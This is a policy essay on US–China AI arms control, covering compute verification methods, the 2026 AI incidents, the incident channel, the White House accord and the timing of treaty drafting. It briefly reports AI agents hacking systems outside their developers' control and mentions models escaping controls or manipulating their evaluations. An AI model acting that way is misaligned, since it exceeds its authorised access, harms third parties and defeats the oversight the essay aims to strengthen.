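Scher and Thiergart's estimates of development time date from November 2024 and assume strong political support. The table's last two columns separate work researchers could finish before a shock from work that needs another government's consent.

| Method | Estimated time | Possible beforehand | Needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Under 1 year | Procedures, inspector training, a registry at home | Entry to foreign data centres |
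| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Tests of suitable limits | Installation and cameras |
| Power signatures of permitted work | Under 2 years | Sensor designs and trials | Sensors and temporary access to code |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Design and attacks by outside testers | Joint approval and fitting |
| Rerunning declared work | 1 to 5 years | Software for comparing results | A computing site both sides trust |
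| New chips with strong security | 2 to 5 years | Design and testing | Trust in the maker, and gradual replacement of old chips |

The power signature estimate put the work at under two years. Kimpson's preprint appeared two years after the estimate, in November 2026, and Kimpson had found no earlier experiment of this kind using sensors outside the chip. So the method had by then reached one chip in a laboratory. This doesn't refute the estimate, which assumed political support that never arrived, but it shows that these periods begin when someone funds the work.

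Very little money has gone into research on verifying AI agreements. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of secure devices in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international agreements and employed about 15 full-time engineers on it. His company would benefit from more funding, but the total would be tiny even if he had missed half the field. *ARIA Scaling Trust* describes a programme on how AI agents can negotiate and cooperate securely, part of a British government initiative backed by nearly £50 million. The programme may therefore produce useful tools without testing treaty verification.

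Verification studies are cheap, and researchers can do them without other countries' consent. They can publish sensor designs, pay hackers to try to defeat them, and write rules for handling ambiguous alarms. A government can also rehearse inspections on its own territory. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether inspectors could confirm compliance without learning secrets. Milton suggests holding similar rehearsals at British data centres.

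Fitting a sensor to every frontier AI chip would take about 20 million devices. Fitting one to each rack of servers would take far fewer, but the measurements would have larger errors. Factories could make some sensors in advance, but nobody could install them in a rival's data centres before an agreement. Baker and colleagues recommend finishing the designs and having skilled attackers test them before mass production, since a flaw found later would affect every device.

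Tracking chips falls between the two. A government can already require companies on its territory to register their chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart urged governments to begin early because following new chips from the factory is much easier than finding old ones. Each year without a registry adds to the number of chips inspectors would later have to find.

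## What governments and companies agreed after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into computer systems that did not belong to their developers. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

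On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei was already the industry's most prominent advocate of slower frontier development. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again.

MIRI's draft treaty and several verification studies were already available, so the autumn was a test of whether prepared texts become agreements after a shock. The test was only partial because the incidents came to light piecemeal and no government faced anything like the danger of the Cuban missile crisis.

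| Result | Date in 2026 | Who took part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Announced 25 September | Two governments | A political commitment |
| White House accord | 29 September | Six American companies | "Morally binding" |
| Paris Call | 9 November | Six governments and ten companies | A declaration |
| UN call for a global framework | 23 November | The UN secretary-general | None |

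### The US–China incident channel

On Sunday 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just finished a weekend of talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House that Thursday.

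On Friday evening the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. Hours earlier, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That description was only partly wrong, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers the channel in one 16-word sentence. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

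China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical, but the American one covers "SI incidents" and the Chinese one "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but neither the State Council nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used it. The difference probably has no practical effect, but it suggests that the two governments issued parallel statements and never signed a common text.

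### Where the channel came from

At a summit in Beijing in May, before the summer's incidents, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. By 21 July, sources expected the talks shortly before Xi's visit in September (Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Bessent would probably have discussed AI with He Lifeng that month even without the incidents, though they may well have prompted his proposal.

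The two countries had also held an earlier round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Fudan University describes that round as an exchange between diplomats and science officials. In 2026 their trade negotiators did most of the coordinating for the AI talks, because they already had a fairly stable and frequently used channel. The most useful groundwork may therefore have been that the two teams were used to meeting each other. Without that, Bessent probably could not have raised the idea and had it accepted within a week.

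Outside experts had been working on similar ideas. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, runs CATALINK, a project on a resilient communications system for preventing conflict. MIRI's staged path and the 2023 draft treaty also include a communication line between governments. Neither government credited any of this work in its announcement, and the Moscow–Washington hotline is so well known that Bessent's staff could have thought of an AI version without reading any of it.

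Amodei proposed a global alert system to the Security Council three days after Bessent announced the American proposal. He suggested that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and set up the alert system after that. The United States and China instead began with the alerts, which they could agree on without any method of verification.

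### The channel and the hotline

| | Moscow–Washington hotline | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Messages between leaders in an emergency | Warnings of serious AI incidents |
| Formal or public proposal to acceptance | 114 days | 5 days |
| Published terms | A signed memorandum with a technical annex | One sentence in each government's statement |
| Who uses it | Heads of government | Not announced |
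| When to use it | An emergency, deliberately left undefined | An "incident", so far undefined |
| Acceptance to first test message | 147 days | Still under development after 48 days |

The United States and China accepted the idea of a channel for AI incidents far faster than the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the idea of a hotline in 1963, but they agreed on much less. The 1963 memorandum settled the hotline's practical details, while the United States and China left nearly all of that work until after their announcement. Bessent said in September that officials would discuss communications protocols for AI incidents at their next meeting, in Shenzhen (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

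The lack of a definition matters more for an alert system than it did for the hotline. A leader could decide when to use the hotline, but an alert system requires officials to recognize that an event is serious enough to report, possibly in the middle of the night and with incomplete information. Guidelines supplied a definition after Chernobyl, but the United States and China had published nothing comparable for AI.

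Neither link needs inspectors, and a test message can confirm that either one works, but not that a government is reporting its own incidents. As Bessent described it, each side would warn the other about incidents involving its own models, so the sender would usually be admitting that something had gone wrong, which the Soviet government was slow to do after Chernobyl.

A breach like the one at Hugging Face has a victim who can report it. But if a model escaped its controls inside a company's own data centre, the other country might never hear of it, and neither might the company's own government unless the company told it. The channel could still help when both sides want to contain an incident, or when one side needs to explain that an attack by its AI was not deliberate. That second use is close to what Schelling had in mind for quick communication in 1960.

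### The channel after the summit

Specialists kept discussing how the dialogue should work. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington. On 10 November, Bessent gave a fuller account of the plan in a speech in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could eventually produce technical findings that both governments accept, which the verification researchers lack.

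Two days later the governments were still developing the channel (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This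 had a clear precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen version is broader, but it calls for human involvement rather than control.

In early December, therefore, the channel appears to have been agreed but not yet working, which isn't slow by the standards of 1963. The closest equivalent to the September announcement is 5 April 1963, when the Soviet delegate accepted the idea of a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum 76 days later and sent the first test message 71 days after that. At the same pace, the United States and China would sign detailed terms on 10 December 2026 and test the channel on 19 February 2027. If they have done neither by the spring, the channel can fairly be called late.

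### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of the leading American AI companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its main term as "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

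Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that broke it would lose some goodwill in Washington, but nobody could sue the company under the accord alone. Vice President JD Vance presented this as deliberate, since the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

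How much the outside evaluators can achieve depends on what they are allowed to see and whether anyone must act on their findings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, and outside evaluators would help only if executives found them harder to ignore, which is presumably why the board is involved.

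Several earlier documents contain similar ideas:

- The companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, already set out internal controls for dangerous models.
- In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order with a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release (PPC Land, 2026, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).
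- In the same week OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as partly a plan to write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

Basu does not trace the accord to any of these, and the similarities are too general to show that it drew on them. But the companies probably found it easy to sign because most had already made similar promises, including in the 2023 voluntary commitments that followed ChatGPT. The accord is narrow, and its parties gave up little. It also binds no foreign company, so it does nothing to reassure Beijing.

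### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

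The name and format recall the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding declaration that President Emmanuel Macron launched for governments and companies in 2018. He may simply have reused a familiar format. The promise of shared alerts resembles the US–China channel. In September, ABC News quoted a consultant, George Chen, suggesting that other countries might follow that precedent. Neither resemblance is evidence of borrowing. Altman had also asked the Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting, so the idea was already widely shared by November.

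On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot require any government to take part. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework for nearly all of the one-year period.

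The United Nations has some groundwork for such a framework. Governments had already created a scientific panel on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has co-chaired, and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The panel could supply technical findings, as the Geneva experts did in 1958, but it has no authority to write obligations for states. The response to an earlier deadline from Guterres suggests that such a framework may be hard to conclude quickly. In 2023 he urged governments to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in 2026 ministers were still calling for negotiations to begin.

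### Why no draft treaty was taken up

None of the four results appears to use text from MIRI's draft treaty or any of the other proposals for limiting AI training. The most obvious reason is that President Trump did not want a limit. He has argued that slowing down would help China catch up. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then warned that even the new dialogue must not drift toward global governance. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. MIRI's draft needs American consent at every stage, so it was in the same position as the limited test ban draft when Khrushchev refused it in August 1962.

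China's position is harder to read. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House and said AI should always remain under human control. But Trump claimed that Beijing, too, wanted to leave things as they were, and there is no sign that Xi offered a treaty text, which would have tested that claim. One of Xi's main requests that week was for looser American controls on chip exports, whereas MIRI's draft would put every large cluster of chips under inspection. In July China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, mainly to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, one of its founders, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not be used to deny countries technology.

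People also disagreed about how to respond to the incidents. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend the company, but the models' safeguards had blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. Governments that accepted his argument would want more open models, and a strict limit on training and research would make those much harder to develop. Amodei and Altman drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same summer, but even Amodei asked for small agreements first.

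Both superpowers meanwhile tightened technology controls on their own. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. China's ministries had proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their export control list, partly because of the risk of AI escaping control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Export controls don't require trust between rivals, but they make shared chip inspections harder to negotiate. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also thought that competition between the two countries made it harder to manage a risk they shared.

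The drafts may have failed because of their own flaws. A narrower text that a government had already proposed would have been a fairer test. But Trump has ruled out limits in general, so better drafting would probably not have changed the result.

The events of that autumn are therefore evidence against the idea that a shock and an available text are enough. Explanations based on political will and narrow scope fit much better, because the two governments quickly accepted a small measure for which they had no published draft. These events don't show how useful a draft would be to leaders who wanted a limit, because one of the two presidents did not want one. The measure they did accept had a smaller gap. In September, the governments could have used an agreed definition of a serious incident, with a list of what to report and to whom.

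## How much time preparation could save in an AI negotiation

A few experts could write a definition of a serious AI incident in weeks. A limit on AI training would take much longer, because governments would need both a treaty text and a way to check each other's compliance. If a shock made the American and Chinese leaders want such a limit, lawyers could draft the text while engineers developed the checks. The governments could not agree until the slower group finished, so preparation would save time only if it shortened that group's work.

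### The longest task

Suppose the final bargaining begins once the text and the verification methods are both ready. The time to agreement is then:

max(drafting, verification) + bargaining

Here "max" means the longer of the two times. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the political window of nine months.

| Case | Drafting (months) | Verification (months) | Bargaining (months) | Total (months) | Within 9 months? |
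|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | 6 | 18 | 2 | 20 | No |
| Text ready | 0 | 18 | 2 | 20 | No |
| Text ready, verification partly prepared | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Narrow deal that needs no new verification | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Having only the text ready saves no time, because lawyers starting from nothing would still finish a year before the engineers. In the third case, all the time saved comes from preparing verification, since lawyers could write a text during the six months the engineers still need.

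To agree within nine months and leave two for bargaining, the governments must finish both drafting and verification in seven. Drafting meets that limit without preparation, but verification must be shortened by at least 11 months. Having a text ready shortens the total only once verification takes less than six months. In the narrow deal, for example, finishing the text beforehand would cut the total from three months to two, but three was already short enough.

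The result depends heavily on how long bargaining takes. If it took four months instead of two, the third case would last ten months and miss the window. The formula also leaves out the wait for willing leaders, which took up most of the time between the missile crisis and the test ban.

Drafting and verification work might not be able to proceed at the same time either. Lawyers can't finish an annex on sensors until engineers know what the sensors can measure. If the two tasks had to run in sequence, the unprepared case would take 26 months, and having a text ready would save six. But lawyers would probably have to rewrite part of that text once the engineers had results, so the saving would be less than six months.

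Governments could also sign before verification is ready. MIRI's draft treaty would rely on inspectors until on-chip methods were ready. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that cheating only has to be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, to make complying rational for each side. The 18 months therefore depend partly on how much doubt about compliance leaders will tolerate, and a bad enough scare might make them tolerate more.

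### Differences from 1963

The three governments that negotiated the test ban owned every bomb it covered. An AI limit could begin with only two governments, which should make agreement easier. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is pessimistic about reviving superpower-era treaties among three nuclear "peers" but more hopeful about agreements on AI in the nuclear domain.

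However, private companies train most of the leading models, so each government would need the legal power to make its companies comply. In the United States that might take an act of Congress. If passing one took 12 months (another invented number), legislation would become the longest task in the third case, and the total would rise from 8 months to 14.

Companies can also weaken a limit by selling access to restricted technology in ways the limit doesn't cover. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found that at least eleven organizations had sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. But some companies might help. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have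 all called for slower development. By contrast, in 1963 the military chiefs who would have to give up nuclear tests were among the main sceptics.

The negotiators of 1963 knew what they were banning. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* says that "AI" covers everything from self-driving cars and facial recognition to ChatGPT, and that officials have to pick specific problems before they can make progress. Choosing those problems could take months, and the formula doesn't include that time.

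Technical change would make the thresholds in an old draft outdated, and it would also shift the balance between the two sides while they negotiated. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, estimates the American lead at six months to a year. If Chinese labs stayed that far behind, they would still pass America's starting level well before a 20-month negotiation ended. A cap that both sides found acceptable in the first month might no longer be acceptable to either by the last month.

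Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than a fixed speed limit. Examples are AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models getting better at manipulating their evaluations. Developers would slow or pause specified work when the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards. These signs would probably stay useful longer than a limit set as a number of operations. But the governments would have to agree that a sign had appeared, possibly during a crisis, and the side in the lead would have a motive to deny it.

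The United States and the Soviet Union also had a standing forum in Geneva, but the United States and China had nothing like it. Before the autumn of 2026, their last official dialogue on AI was a single round in May 2024. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, called the gap of more than two years remarkable. Even the 2024 round had gone badly, with the Americans sending technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks and the Chinese sending diplomats who complained about chip controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

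The two countries do have emergency lines, including a Beijing–Washington hotline from 1998 and a direct telephone link added in 2008, both listed by Lawfare. Officials can use these in a crisis but can't negotiate a treaty over them. The dialogue announced in September 2026 may eventually become a forum like the one in Geneva, though ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes both governments as still working out their positions and recruiting experts.

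The leaders of 2026 are better placed in one respect, because they meet more often. Kennedy and Khrushchev met only once, in Vienna in 1961. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November, and AsiaOne reported that a fourth meeting would follow in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Leaders who meet that often can give negotiators new instructions quickly, so the lack of a permanent committee may delay talks by weeks rather than years.

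### Can unequal rivals agree?

McGuire thinks an agreement to govern AI development is extremely unlikely for now, however well anyone prepares it. He argues that Washington and Moscow limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one of them had decided it could not win. Most of the treaties he lists set the same limits for both sides. The clearest exception is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race.

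China still believes it can overtake the United States, so McGuire thinks it will not accept a limit that stops it from trying. He wants Washington to widen its lead until Beijing gives up on catching up and prefers an early deal. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that American policymakers want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate.

The 1963 test ban fits this theory badly. McGuire counts it as a treaty between equals because it restricted both sides identically and both already had plenty of test data. But Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, and the Joint Chiefs wanted more tests to keep the United States ahead. The Soviet Union was the weaker side when it signed, but it had not given up the race, and it went on to reach the parity that McGuire sees in the treaties of the 1970s.

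McGuire could reasonably reply that the treaty allowed underground tests and so held neither side back much. But then the theory applies only to agreements that slow the competition, and an incident channel doesn't slow it. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She points out that it would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Bessent likewise told CNBC that keeping humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

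A strict training cap is much closer to the cases McGuire has in mind. The Soviet Union and later Pakistan refused to stop producing nuclear material because they were behind, and China could object to a cap for the same reason. But McGuire lists only a few treaties, and they all involve the same two countries.

His theory also allows for a deal if the gap closes instead of widening. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that collaboration had become the rational American policy. In October 2026 they added that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If they are right about China, widening the lead would not produce the surrender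 McGuire hopes for. Threats did work quickly on Syria, but Syria was far weaker than China and had no comparable way to retaliate.

McGuire's strategy would take time even if it worked. If Chinese labs stopped improving altogether, extending a one-year lead to two years would still take another year, and extending a six-month lead that far would take 18 months. Engineers could spend that time on verification. The parity argument is therefore a reason to expect no broad agreement soon, but not a reason for governments to delay work on verification, the slowest part of the preparation.

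### Drafting first or talking first

MIRI wants the preparation done before a crisis creates the political will, as Schelling did in 1960. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), the organizers of a new initiative urge governments, companies and experts to shape AI together before choices made now limit later options.

The longest-task calculation supports starting early but gives little support to starting with the treaty text. The first stage of MIRI's own staged path includes early research on verification, along with diplomacy to build a consensus. Its draft treaty may still help engineers, because they can't decide what a sensor must detect without some idea of the rule. But a page listing the main prohibitions and thresholds would probably serve that purpose almost as well as fifteen articles.

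Others would work on political relations first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in September that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren's more detailed proposal, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They find that past dialogues lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides saw some benefit in attending.

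Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked even less of the leaders. She told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only had to "create political space" by acknowledging the risks to both countries (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise presents dialogue as a way to make slower development possible later.

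This view fits the history better than a treaty-first approach does. Unwillingness was the main obstacle in August 1962 and again in the autumn of 2026, and talks don't reliably overcome it. More than three years of talks in Geneva had produced no test ban by January 1962. Comparisons with the Cold War may even put Beijing off. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls that when he told a Chinese counterpart how the superpowers built up nuclear coordination after the missile crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

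Regular talks can also settle technical facts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two governments begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. If officials turned such results into shared findings, they would shorten the verification work as well as improve relations. The Geneva experts produced shared findings of this kind on atmospheric nuclear tests in 1958.

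Governments can pursue talks and verification research at the same time. Engineers can test sensors without ministers' involvement, and the field has been so small that a modest grant could expand it noticeably. Senior officials' time is scarcer, and before a crisis they would probably use it better on talks than on drafting a treaty neither president wants.

### Objections to early drafting

Dodge and Hochberg make the broadest objection: they oppose any AI arms control, and therefore any preparation for it. They argue that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it cheated. They also consider verification impossible, because the same model can write legal briefs and phishing campaigns, and inspectors would see no change in the inventory when its use changed.

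Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can tell from a data centre's equipment what people use a model for, but a training limit would restrict chips and computation, which are easier to observe. They want to deny China advanced chips because a few Western and allied suppliers control them. Having so few suppliers would also help inspectors count new chips, although the smuggling cases Dodge and Hochberg cite would be a problem for both policies. Their claim that Beijing strongly prefers AI arms control also seems inconsistent with China's record. The Council on Foreign Relations' article on how Trump should approach the talks describes China as extremely sceptical of arms control and unwilling to accept substantive limits with the United States.

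The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes signing anything binding. Other navies planned around the limits of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty for years, and were at a disadvantage when Japan withdrew in 1934. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street fears that an AI dialogue could gradually lead to similar commitments. A draft treaty would make this easier, since officials would already have the commitments in writing.

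Both examples are serious warnings about preparation, for different reasons. The naval treaty set limits for a kind of fleet that went out of date, and the thresholds in an old AI draft could also go out of date. The biological convention had no inspections. R Street blames both failures partly on the difficulty of verification, which is a reason to work more on verification before anyone signs.

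A published proposal also gives opponents something to attack. In September 2026, Amodei wrote an essay calling for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued controls on the chips China can buy. Within days, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". Critics could quote many more sentences from a treaty draft, and a private group's draft wouldn't show what either government might accept. When governments write the text, the other side's objections at least show what it won't accept, as Kuznetsov's did in 1962.

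### Agreeing to something bad in haste

Frightened leaders who are handed a finished text might sign it without enough thought. R Street worries that finance officials could produce binding commitments simply because a summit is expected to produce results. Earlier drafting can reduce this danger by giving officials time to review the text. In 1963, the late alarm over the test ban's wording concerned a new phrase, not the clauses officials had reviewed for months.

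That protection comes from the review, though, and MIRI's draft has been reviewed far less. In a panic, leaders might accept its restrictions on publishing research, or its advance promise to tolerate military strikes, because the clauses were already there. Keeping a clause would be easier than removing it, since anyone who wanted it removed would have to explain why and persuade the other side. The pressure to accept such clauses would be greatest if the only text available were a broad one.

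The Western governments avoided that problem in 1962 by proposing a narrow draft alongside a comprehensive one. AI negotiators could do the same, and could add an expiry date like the five-year term Finke recommends. Governments could also ask opponents to look for flaws in a draft before a crisis, when a delay does little harm. Ratification gives one more chance to catch mistakes. The American and Chinese governments announced their incident channel without a step like ratification, which is acceptable for a telephone line but would be reckless for a worldwide limit on research.
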